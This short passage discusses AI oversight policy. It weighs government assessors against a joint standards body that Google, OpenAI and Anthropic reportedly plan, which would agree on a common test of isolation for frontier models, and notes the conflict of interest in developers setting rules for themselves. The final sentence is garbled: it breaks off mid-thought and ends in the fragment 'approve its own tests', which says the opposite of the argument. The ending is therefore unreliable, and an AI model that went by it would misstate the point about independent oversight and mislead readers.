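The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could agree on a common test of isolation fairly quickly, but its founders would be setting rules for themselves. A government assessor would avoid that conflict of interest, but given AISI's experience in July, someone else should also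 approve its own tests.
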